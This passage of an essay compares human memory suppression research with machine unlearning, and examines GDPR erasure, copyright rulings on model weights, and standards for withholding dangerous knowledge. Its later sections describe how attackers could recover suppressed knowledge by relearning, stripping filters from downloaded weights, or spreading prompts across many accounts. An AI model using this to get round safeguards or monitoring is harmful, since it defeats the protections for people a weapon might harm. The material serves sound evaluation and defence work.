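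Erasure is supposed to exploit reconsolidation, in which a recalled memory becomes unstable and has to stabilise again. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats heard the tone once, a day after training, and began extinction between ten minutes and an hour later. Their fear did not return in any of the three ways. A similar procedure appeared to work in people who had learned to associate coloured squares with mild shocks to the wrist. In mice, it worked one day after training but not after 30 days, which is discouraging for patients with old traumas.

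Other laboratories have had trouble repeating these results. Luyten and Beckers (2017) could not reproduce the effect in rats, and a preregistered replication by Chalkia and colleagues (2020) found no lasting reduction of fear in people. Other ways of interfering with reconsolidation have had some success. Guo and colleagues also review six experiments with 84 healthy people, in which magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex ten minutes after a reminder reduced bodily signs of fear and prevented their return.

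A memory may survive even when the fear it caused does not return. Guo and colleagues describe rats that had learned to associate a shock with light stimulation of nerve fibres leading to the amygdala, a region central to fear. Weakening those connections abolished the fear response, and strengthening them again restored it. *Rehebbilitating Memory* adds that a second dose of a protein-blocking drug can reverse the amnesia caused by a first dose given after recall, even though the first dose was supposed to have stopped the memory from stabilising again.

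### From animals to people

Nobody has repeated the tagging experiments in people, since they require genetic changes to neurons and light inside the brain. The human evidence is that people sometimes remember when given a cue, recall things later that they couldn't recall before, relearn forgotten material faster than new material (called savings), and occasionally recover from clinical amnesia. *An "Engram-Centric" Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias* (2025) discusses patients with functional amnesia, whose brain scans are usually normal and who sometimes regain lost memories. It suggests that their engrams had become silent, but this is a hypothesis based on the mouse experiments. For early childhood, *Retrosplenial cortex maturation aligns with the transition from infant forgetting* (August 2026) states that infant memories survive but retrieval fails.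 The direct evidence for this comes from reactivating cells in rodents.

The animals in these experiments forgot because of time, drugs, immaturity or new experience, not because they were trying to, so the experiments cannot establish whether a memory's trace stays intact when people forget by suppressing it. The closest parallel is a test in which O'Leary and colleagues repeatedly returned mice to the training box without the objects. After a week, these mice no longer preferred a new object, although other mice still did. When the researchers silenced the tagged cells during the visits, the memory lasted, so the forgetting seems to have required the memory's cells to be active. O'Leary and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation for the lost preference. The mice explored both objects for an unusually long time, and may have remembered the old one but found its return interesting.

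## What the comparison with human forgetting supports

Some unlearning researchers have drawn on human memory for a definition of forgetting, ideas about methods, or predictions about which facts a model will leak. Philosophers have asked whether we can demand the same kind of forgetting from people and AI systems. None of them has given people and models the same test, so the comparison depends on how closely separate experiments match.

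### Human forgetting as a source of ideas

Tempel, Niederée and colleagues (2019), in *Temporarily Unavailable*, reviewed research on memory inhibition and proposed imitating inhibition in software that manages personal files. They see it as efficient because it weakens memories that would interfere with the current task and then wears off. In some of the studies they cite, the effect had vanished after a day or a week, though few experimenters have measured how long it lasts.

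Their software gives each document a "memory buoyancy" that falls when nobody uses it and rises when the user opens related documents. For a document last opened at time $t_a$, one version is

$$e^{-(t-t_a)/s},$$

where $s$ sets how slowly the value fades. If $s$ is ten days, buoyancy drops below 0.5 after about a week, and a program with that threshold hides the document. A "show forgotten" button brings it back. This is a sensible use of the psychology, but someone who asks for deletion wants the opposite of a program that can restore everything.

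Tempel and colleagues call inhibited memories "temporarily unavailable" because such memories are harder to recall from any cue, which the researchers take as a sign that the memories themselves are weaker. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, however, a memory that returns without new learning was available all along.

*Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (Tan and Gong, 2025) uses human forgetting to argue that developers should be able to unlearn knowledge as well as particular training examples. People tend to lose details and keep general concepts. There is also a practical reason: regulators, business customers and users have no access to the training data and can only describe what a model should forget.

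In a trial, they made CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, forget some breeds of dog but not the broader groups they belong to, such as retrievers. Their method cut accuracy on the forgotten breeds from 93.4 to 2.0 percent. Accuracy on the same dogs' broader groups rose from 86.2 to 88.2 percent, while accuracy on the other breeds fell from 65.6 to 54.6 percent. This looks rather like a person forgetting a dog's breed but still knowing that it was a retriever.

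The resemblance faded when Tan and Gong tested the model on a different collection of pet photographs, where it kept about 73 percent of its original accuracy on the forgotten breeds. The forgetting part of their loss may help to explain this. If $s(x,y)$ is how well picture $x$ matches breed $y$, they minimise

$$\max\Big[0,\; m + s(x,y) - \max_{y'\neq y} s(x,y')\Big].$$

The loss reaches zero once some other breed outscores the right one by the margin $m$, so training only has to change the ranking on the pictures it uses. Tan and Gong acknowledge that erased knowledge is hard to tell from masked knowledge. They also acknowledge that someone could object to the comparison with human forgetting because aeroplanes do not fly the way birds do, but their practical argument does not depend on that comparison.

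Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, rely on the human experiments more directly. They cite the Think/No-Think task, directed forgetting and attempts to disrupt recalled memories as support for a two-step approach they call "blur + reinforce". The first step makes the unwanted material less visible in behaviour, and the second strengthens what should stay. In their example of helping a person forget a text, nobody can check whether the person behaves as if they had never read it, so Xu and Strohmer ask only that the person's responses reveal nothing about it.

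For a model, they imagine an auditor who flips a fair coin. On heads ($Z=1$) the auditor gives the model an input from the retain set, and on tails ($Z=0$) an input from a mixture of the retain and forget sets. For every set $D$ of possible outputs $\hat Y$, the model must satisfy

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{P(Z=0\mid \hat Y\in D)}{P(Z=1\mid \hat Y\in D)}\le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, the output reveals almost nothing about the coin. A separate condition protects performance on the retain set.

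A model can meet this definition without forgetting anything. Suppose the inputs ask for people's birth cities, and twelve cities are equally common within both the retain set and the forget set. A model that remembers everyone's birth city then gives each city as its answer a twelfth of the time on both heads and tails. The ratio is 1, so the model passes even with $\varepsilon=0$. The definition compares the overall mix of answers, whereas a Think/No-Think experiment checks each answer against the word the person learned.

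The human evidence is also weaker than Xu and Strohmer suggest. They write that suppression "reliably diminishes" later access to a memory, but the average loss is small, and some careful replications found none. Their point about the person who read a text is true of people but less true of models, since researchers can retrain small models and compare.

### Predictions borrowed from memory research

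Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, tested how easily image generators recover an object they have unlearned. They used a few pictures of the object to produce more training images, then trained a small add-on to the model. Their recovery score is the share of the lost performance that returned:

$$\frac{\text{after relearning}-\text{after unlearning}}{\text{original}-\text{after unlearning}}.$$

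The table gives the score in percent for five unlearning methods.

| Method | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 92 | 75 | 48 |
| ESD | 81 | 72 | 49 |
| SalUn | 85 | 62 | 51 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| SH | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Polowczyk and colleagues call easily reversed forgetting "short-term". They think that the generator still encodes the object in such cases but that the words in the prompt no longer trigger it. In "long-term" forgetting, they think something else has replaced the object. These labels have little to do with short-term and long-term memory in psychology, which differ in how long they hold information, because the passage of time alone does not restore what a generator has unlearned.

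The labels also depend on which object is being forgotten. Polowczyk and colleagues classify SalUn as long-term because it resisted recovery on another concept, but it recovered more of its ability to draw parachutes than ESD, which they classify as short-term. The score isn't compared with that of a generator that never saw a parachute, so part of the recovery may be new learning from the pictures.

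Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested a prediction drawn from John Anderson's spreading activation theory of memory. In this theory, thinking of one concept activates the concepts connected to it, so people retrieve well-connected memories more easily. Shah and colleagues reasoned that if unlearning only suppresses a model's answers, well-connected facts should still leak most, but if it disrupts how the model represents the facts, this pattern should break down.

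They built one network of names from the Harry Potter novels and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators, linking names that appear together. They then scored each question $x$ by

$$\sum_{n\in x}\text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)},$$

where $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the question mentions name $n$ and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest central figure. A question that mentions a central character once and a character two links away once scores $1+0.85^2\approx1.72$.

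Before unlearning, four language models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights were more likely to answer a question correctly if it had a higher score, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.51. After WHP, which trains a model to continue the forgotten text in generic ways, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers, they were negative for every model on both subjects, ranging from −0.14 to −0.25.

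Shah and colleagues also reworded questions to change their scores, for instance by naming a particular bill instead of writing "the legislation". The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after rewording.

| Change to the question | WHP | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Low score raised | 11 → 69 | 13 → 4 |
| High score lowered | 74 → 12 | 37 → 62 |

They conclude that WHP leaves the route to a fact intact and that gradient ascent damages it. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, though the change of sign is interesting. A question that names the bill is more specific, so it may simply be a better cue. After gradient ascent, the high-score questions in their original wording got more correct answers than the low-score ones (37 against 13 percent), the reverse of what a negative correlation would suggest. Questions worded as if from an authority had the highest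 average scores, yet after gradient ascent they got 5 to 17 percentage points more correct answers than plain questions in all eight comparisons.

Even a negative correlation would not show erasure. Gradient ascent trains against the forgotten text, so it may most strongly suppress names that recur there, even if the model still encodes the facts in its lower layers. The scores may be more useful for deciding what to test. A classifier predicted which questions would get correct answers, with an AUROC of up to 0.834, using the scores and the unlearning method, model size, subject and style of question.

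### Human and machine tests side by side

| In people | In models | What both ask | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Output tests | Does the answer come out? | A tester can read the probability a model gives to each answer |
| Independent cues | Paraphrases | Does forgetting depend on the cue? | A paraphrase usually keeps the name |
| Savings | Relearning tests | Is relearning faster than new learning? | A tester can train the same model without the fact |
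| Brain decoding | Linear probes | Does internal activity carry the information? | A tester can record every activation in a model |

Free recall resembles an output test because, in both, a missing answer can have several causes. For example, a person may be holding a word back, or a model may be refusing to answer. But recalling a word strengthens a person's memory of it, so each test changes what the next one measures. Tests of a model avoid this problem because a tester can question it repeatedly without changing its weights.

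The two kinds of test also use different baselines. Think/No-Think compares suppressed words with words that people learned and did not suppress, whereas testers measure over-suppression in a model against a never-taught one. Liu, Hulbert and colleagues' students still recalled 80 percent of the suppressed words from the original cues. Someone who had never studied the pair would almost never answer "roach" to "ordeal", so these students were nowhere near over-suppression. If $S$ is the score after suppression, $B$ the score for learned but unsuppressed material and $N$ the score without any learning, then

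$$\text{forgetting in Think/No-Think}=B-S,\qquad \text{over-suppression}=N-S.$$

To test for over-suppression in people, an experimenter could ask them to name an insect beginning with "r". The result would show over-suppression only if people who had suppressed "roach" gave that answer less often than people who had never studied it.

The word "suppression" means different things in the two fields. For Yoon and colleagues, suppression in a model is a change to the probabilities of its outputs and "not a deletion criterion". In psychology, suppression is something a person does, and researchers measure the forgetting afterwards, when the person is trying to remember. By contrast, a block in a model's last layer stays active during the test. A closer match to the last phase of Think/No-Think would be to switch off a model's filter, or train away its refusals, and then ask for the fact.

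Independent cues are a stricter test than most paraphrases. "Insect" leads to "roach" without the original cue, "ordeal", whereas the paraphrase "Which city is Tarn's birthplace?" still contains Tarn's name. Reverse questions come closer to independent cues because they start from Oslo. Yu and colleagues call forgetting superficial if it affects one phrasing of an answer and deep if it affects all reasonable paraphrases, but even deep forgetting describes only the model's outputs.

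Results from models also give psychologists reason to be cautious about treating forgetting with independent cues as a sign of a weaker memory. Kaleem's models with frozen lower layers answered reworded questions wrongly almost as often as never-taught models did, although those layers still carried most of the facts. A block near the output can therefore produce forgetting that persists when questions are reworded. This doesn't show that brains work the same way, but it does show that the inference is not safe in general.

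Human savings experiments and relearning tests on models are the best match. Nelson's shuffled pairs and Zhou's mismatched facts both control for familiarity with the material. A tester can go further with a model by training an otherwise identical one without the fact, which nobody can do with a person. The human savings experiments described earlier studied material that people had forgotten over time, so they don't show whether people relearn suppressed memories faster.

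In brain decoding, researchers train a classifier on brain scans to recognise what someone is seeing or remembering. This is similar to linear probing, but the measurements are much coarser because each point in a scan combines the activity of a great many neurons. Failing to find a memory in a scan is therefore even weaker evidence of its absence than failing to find information with a probe. The light stimulation experiments in mice are closer to activation patching and steering, because researchers change neural activity and observe the animal's behaviour.

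### What people and models can be asked to forget

Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, distinguish three modes of forgetting. In the strongest, someone never knows something or forgets it so completely that it is as if they had never known it. In the second, they forget it imperfectly, so it may resurface. In the weakest, they know it but choose not to act on it. Aslam and colleagues call this suppression and do not count it as true forgetting.

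Basu (2022), in *The Importance of Forgetting*, argues that people sometimes have a duty to forget things about others, such as a past that no longer fits who someone has become. Other considerations, such as the public's right to know about misconduct, can outweigh this duty. Basu also describes three forms of forgetting. No-trace forgetting removes the memory entirely. Archival forgetting lets the memory fade into the background, like an email on the 137th page of an inbox. Siloing walls a memory off so that it plays no part in a person's reasoning.

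| Mode of forgetting | In a model | Nearest form in people |
|---|---|---|
| Never knowing, or forgetting exactly | Filtering the data or retraining without it | No-trace forgetting |
| Forgetting imperfectly | Approximate unlearning | Archival forgetting, loosely |
| Knowing but not acting | Filters and other guardrails | Siloing |

The match is rough because an archived email comes back word for word, while people partly rebuild a memory when they recall it, as Basu points out. The middle row also classifies models by method, which can be misleading. For example, although Kaleem's frozen-layer models went through approximate unlearning, they fit the definition of knowing but not acting. Aslam and colleagues want developers to state which mode they aim for and to justify choosing a weaker one. Developers would also need tests to show which mode the model has reached.

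Siloing requires more than most filters provide. Suppose a filter removes every mention of Oslo, but the model still uses the city to work out which country Mirela Tarn was born in. The model has not siloed the fact, because the fact still affects its reasoning. Evaluators can test for this by asking indirect questions.

Aslam and colleagues argue that we may demand more of AI developers than of our friends. They start from the premise that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do even in principle. A friend cannot erase the memory of something embarrassing you did, so you cannot fairly demand it. A developer does not have this excuse, because they can retrain a model without certain data. Aslam and colleagues conclude that stronger forms of forgetting "may now also be obligatory".

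The "may" is important because the principle implies that a person who cannot do something has no duty to do it, but not that a person who can do something must. Aslam and colleagues therefore need a further reason, which they give by analogy. If a state collects detailed records of where its citizens go, even a perfect guarantee never to use them may not satisfy those citizens, because they object to the state having the records at all. The analogy gives anyone who finds it convincing a reason to demand removal from a model too, but it gives no such reason to people who think the harm lies only in use or disclosure.

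A common objection to retraining is that it costs too much, but Aslam and colleagues point out that Stability AI retrained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, after removing explicit material from the training data. Copies of the earlier version still circulate. Under the principle, nobody can demand that the company erase those copies, because it has no power to recall them. Aslam and colleagues therefore ask whether the company should ever have released the earlier version, or trained it on largely unchecked data.

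Basu considers the same principle as an objection to any human duty to forget, and gives two replies. One is that we already hold people responsible for some things they cannot control. The other, which Basu prefers, is that people have some indirect control over forgetting, because they can stop dwelling on a memory and let it fade. Basu also cites directed forgetting experiments as evidence of control. Those experiments mostly show that people can keep new words from being stored well or make a list harder to recall. That kind of control might be enough for archival forgetting or siloing, but not for no-trace forgetting, which Basu considers probably impossible.

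Basu also observes that deliberate erasure requires somebody to know what to erase. For example, a developer who keeps the forget set to test the unlearned model still has the information, even if the model has lost it.

### Two arguments that go too far

Basu gives some support to the argument that blocking an answer is enough for a machine because blocking a memory counts as forgetting in a person. If we don't let a memory affect us, Basu writes, "we are treating the item as forgotten". But the experiments on suppression set a very low standard. People still recall most of the words they suppress, and no developer would accept an unlearned model that still answered most of the questions it was meant to forget.

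We also accept that people block off a memory without erasing it, partly because they can't erase it, whereas developers can sometimes erase information from a model. Someone who downloads a model can also copy it and remove the block, which a stranger can't do with a friend's brain. Where blocking is enough, as it may be for a hosted model, the reason is users' limited access, not the model's resemblance to people.

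The human evidence doesn't establish that suppression only ever hides a memory, so it doesn't show that a suppressed model must still hold the information. The losses in recognition and detail suggest that the memory itself may weaken, and the experiments that used light to recover lost memories did not test deliberate suppression.

Even if suppression always left human memories intact, gradient ascent might still erase information from a model. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, two unlearning methods hid most facts learned in pretraining without removing them, but may have removed most of the invented birth years. If the outcome can differ this much between two kinds of fact, we can only find out whether a model has lost a particular fact by testing that model.

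## Which standard each purpose needs

A test can show what a model has lost, but whether it has lost enough depends on what the developer owes the person who wants something forgotten.

### Whether a model holds personal data

Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, applies when, for example, people withdraw consent or an organisation had no right to use their data. It has exceptions, including some for free expression and research, and does not mention AI models. Cooper and colleagues note that unlearning researchers often assume the article covers trained models as well as training data, though this is still debated. They think deleting a whole model at one person's request would usually go too far, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data.

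The dispute is about whether weights contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that they do not. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and keeps only the statistical relations between them. On this view, nobody can demand erasure from the model itself, although people keep their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The law would then require only a working output filter for a finished model.

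The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view that December in its Opinion 28/2024. It treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract the data directly from the model or obtain it through prompts, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may order a developer that trained on data unlawfully to erase part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model.

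The Board's test resembles the requirement that information be unrecoverable within a stated budget, except that the opinion gives no figure for the budget. The result can also depend on who has access, since a public model is exposed to unknown people using unknown methods, while only employees can use an internal one.

Hamburg's argument is a weak description of what models store. Kaleem's models could match invented people to their cities only after training on those facts, so the link must be in the weights, regardless of how the model splits words into tokens. Experiments can't settle whether such a link is "personal data", because that is a legal question.

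Two later developments make the duty more flexible. In February 2025, the French regulator, the CNIL, accepted that cost or technical impossibility can sometimes justify refusing a request that concerns a model. Where the right does apply, the CNIL will consider which reasonable solutions the developer has. In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in EDPS v SRB that data with names replaced by codes are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. The case did not involve AI, but by the same reasoning, a model's weights might be personal data for a developer who can extract names from them and not for a user who cannot.

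### What Dorian is owed

Aslam and colleagues imagine a man named Dorian, whom anonymous posters falsely accused of fraud. The posts never spread and later disappeared from the web, but a developer had already collected them for training. Because Dorian's name is unusual, the model linked it firmly to the accusation and now repeats it even when people ask about something else. He wants this link removed, but the model can still describe him as an entrepreneur and a skilled gardener. Aslam and colleagues think he would expect complete removal and doubt that approximate unlearning can provide it.

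Retraining suits this case unusually well because the developer can list the posts and no other document contains the accusation. A model retrained without the posts would have no basis for the accusation, and its behavior is the standard for an unlearned model. Because language models sometimes invent things, the retrained model might still mention fraud in one of every thousand descriptions of Dorian, and an unlearned model should do so about as often. If the unlearned model refused questions about his honesty that it answers about everyone else, people might conclude that he had something to hide.

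A filter works less well here. To block the accusation specifically, it needs an entry that connects Dorian with fraud, so the company would be creating a new record of the claim. A filter also doesn't stop the model from using the accusation in a decision. If a landlord asks the model to rank applicants for a flat, the model could put Dorian last without writing the word "fraud". An evaluator can check for this by submitting the same application under his name and under many others.

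Even if the filter were perfect and the accusation could never resurface, Dorian could still object to the model retaining it, on Aslam and colleagues' surveillance analogy. Citizens may similarly object to a state holding records of their movements even if it promises never to use them.

The best reply is that the analogy depends on the state's power to break its promise. Officials could open the files at any time, and people who know this may change their behavior. If the state had encrypted the files and destroyed every key, citizens could still demand an apology or compensation for the collection, but deleting the files would not protect them any further. Likewise, a trace in the weights does Dorian no new harm if nobody, including the developer, can read or use it.

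This reply is a good objection to the demand that the model match a retrained one in every detail. It does not justify relying on a filter, because the developer can switch it off. If Dorian accepts the reply, he can still insist that even the developer be unable to recover the accusation. If he thinks the developer wronged him by using the posts at all, he has reason to insist on retraining. Either way, the developer also has to delete the posts from its stored training data, where any employee could otherwise read them.

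The case for erasure is weaker for other requests. In 2014, Mario Costeja González won a case that made Google remove outdated reports of his financial difficulties from its search results, but the newspaper pages stayed online. The court considered it enough to make the information harder to find, and that may also be enough for a model when the facts are true and legitimately public. Aslam and colleagues suggest that regulators require close to exact forgetting for sensitive personal data and perhaps allow filters for some public information.

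### Whether the weights contain a copy

Copyright holders can object to a copy of their work as well as to what a chatbot shows its users. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich seemed to disagree in their rulings on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Simple requests, such as asking for the refrain of a named song, produced the lyrics. The law firm Bird & Bird reports in *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* that the court thought the texts too long and complex to have been reproduced by coincidence. GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were. In a translation by another firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), the court called them "reproducibly fixed in the models" and left open how memorisation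 works in detail. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the court counted both the memorised lyrics and the chatbot's answers as reproductions.

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training after admitting that it had no evidence of any training in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). On one of the remaining questions, High Court judge Joanna Smith ruled that Stability AI had not brought an "infringing copy" into the country. She wrote that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns and features (quoted in the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin, 2026).

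Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the facts. The Munich judges had seen the model output the lyrics. Smith ruled on the basis that Stable Diffusion had never stored Getty's pictures. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that her ruling therefore covers only models that store no copy of the work. Smith also reasoned that a model stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image Loses Copyright Infringement Claim Against Stability AI*. On both courts' reasoning, erasing a work from the weights should therefore end the objection to the model itself, though not liability for earlier copying. On the Munich court's reasoning, a filter would not end that objection, because the lyrics would still be in the weights.

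Frosio objects in *Copyright in Formaldehyde* (2025) that the Munich court misunderstood how machine learning works and wrongly treated memorisation as reproduction. The objection would be strong if the court had inferred that the model contained a copy of every work used in training. It is weaker for these lyrics, because a model that recites a long text on a simple request must encode enough information to rebuild it. Whether the law should call that a copy is a separate question.

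Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). Later that month, Smith (2025), in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, allowed Getty to appeal on a point "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

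Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy without containing a copy. If the court agrees, erasing the pictures might not help Stability AI, because the objection would be to how the company made the model. Only retraining without the pictures would clearly answer that objection. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter the UK only when someone downloads them, so even if Getty wins, the web version, which runs on servers abroad, would presumably not infringe.

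### What later cases add

In July 2026, the Munich court went further in a case that GEMA brought against Suno, whose software generates music. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, GEMA entered the lyrics, title and style of six well-known songs but did not specify the melody, harmony or rhythm, and repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. Lyrics influence where the stresses fall, but the same words fit many tunes. When the original melody appeared, the court concluded that it had come from the model rather than the prompt. Suno objected that its weights could not hold even 1 percent of the training data, but GEMA had claimed only that they held these six songs.

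If a model produces a protected melody once in 176 attempts on average, a tester who tries 50 times will miss it about three times out of four. The tester would need 526 attempts for a 95 percent chance of finding it. But more attempts also make an accidental resemblance more likely when the tester picks the best match from all the outputs. Running the same prompts on a model that never learned the song would show how likely such a resemblance is. The court refused an expert opinion, in part because Suno had offered no other explanation for the matches. Its conclusion is plausible for a long melody but would be less safe for a short phrase.

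The court held Suno directly liable for offering the model and for its outputs because the model had both memorised the songs and produced them in response to open-ended prompts. An effective filter would remove the second condition but leave the copies in the weights. The court treated those copies as a separate infringement that does not depend on the model reproducing the songs repeatably.

An exception in EU law permits copying for text and data mining. Meese read the OpenAI ruling as denying this exception to training itself, while Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) read the ruling as applying the exception to any training that does not lead to memorisation. The Suno ruling supports the second reading but adds that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover any training on protected works. Suno can still appeal.

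American law may set a lower standard. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect US courts to find a copy in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they find this unsatisfying as policy. Under that rule, good suppression could change the legal status of the weights themselves, at least for a hosted model. Anyone who downloads the weights may be able to remove the block easily.

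Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so they can repeat an article even after it has been erased from their weights. Szpunar (2026), an advocate general who advises the EU's highest court, addresses this in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, an opinion on the court's first case about generative AI. A Hungarian publisher had complained about Google's Gemini chatbot. Szpunar found nothing to suggest that Google had trained on the publisher's articles and treated the questions about training as hypothetical. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports Szpunar's advice that live retrieval can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. The opinion does not bind the court, but the judges often follow such advice, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026).

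Developers have so far chosen the standard case by case. When users found that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot reproduced public code, GitHub added a filter for exact matches and left the model's learned patterns in place, as Aslam and colleagues describe. The filter could miss a copied program with renamed variables. When Stability AI retrained Stable Diffusion without explicit pictures, it kept work by artists who had asked for it to be removed. The company was already paying for a new training run, so cost alone does not explain why it kept their work.

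### Dangerous knowledge: who can reach the model

The purpose of removing weapons knowledge is to protect anyone a weapon might harm. They need the model not to help an attacker, whether or not a particular biology paper influenced its weights. Matching a model retrained without the data is therefore the wrong test, and it is often undefined because there is no exact forget set. Over-suppression does little harm unless it also blocks legitimate biology.

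For a hosted model that users reach only through text, blocking retrieval can be enough if the block withstands determined attackers. Suppose one carefully written prompt in 10,000 gets a dangerous answer. If the provider stops an attacker after 100 prompts, the attacker succeeds about 1 percent of the time. With a thousand accounts, the same attacker can send 100,000 prompts and is almost certain to succeed. The provider therefore has to limit an attacker's total attempts across accounts.

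If customers can fine-tune a hosted model, the provider also has to run relearning tests through the fine-tuning service customers use, with its limits and data checks switched on. A stolen model has no account limits or monitoring, so a developer who relies on suppression also relies on computer security to prevent theft.

Publishing a model's weights removes account limits and monitoring, so blocking retrieval offers little protection. Before release, the developer needs evidence that the knowledge can't be recovered even with a large budget. The best evidence of this kind so far comes from the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data.

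The evaluation should assume attackers have the resources they could plausibly obtain, including data. Removing instructions from a model gains little if attackers already have the complete text. A developer has more reason to keep out knowledge that is scattered across thousands of papers, because a model that has already combined it saves attackers much more work. A developer who plans to publish a hosted model later should apply the stricter standard from the start, since filtering has to happen before training.

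### Matching the standard to the purpose

The recommendations in this table are inferences from the experiments and rulings described so far. No law or single study sets them out, and an appeal could change the rows on copyright.

| Purpose | Access | Suitable standard | Minimum tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the use of someone's data | Any | Match a model trained without the data | Checkable record of the retraining; for approximate methods, comparison with several retrained models, including a check for over-suppression |
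| Keep a private or false claim from other people | Hosted | Block retrieval | Reworded, indirect and translated questions; many samples; decisions with the name changed; a never-taught control |
| Keep a private or false claim from other people | Public weights | Make it unrecoverable | The tests above, plus probes and relearning tests with the same control |
| Stop a chatbot from reproducing a work | Hosted | Block retrieval | Hundreds of repeated simple prompts; a search for near-copies; a test of the whole system, including web search |
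| Remove a copy from the weights | Any, where the law treats memorised works as copies | Make the work unrecoverable | Extraction attempts with filters off and full access to the weights; a model not trained on the work as control |
| Withhold dangerous knowledge | Hosted, text only | Block retrieval under attack | Attackers who adapt their prompts; limits that hold across accounts; a test of whether monitoring notices them |
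| Withhold dangerous knowledge | Hosted, with fine-tuning | Make it unrecoverable through the service | Relearning tests through the customer service, scored on facts left out of the training |
| Withhold dangerous knowledge | Public weights | Make it unrecoverable within a large stated budget | Relearning at several budgets and learning rates; more than one kind of internal search; a filtered model as control |
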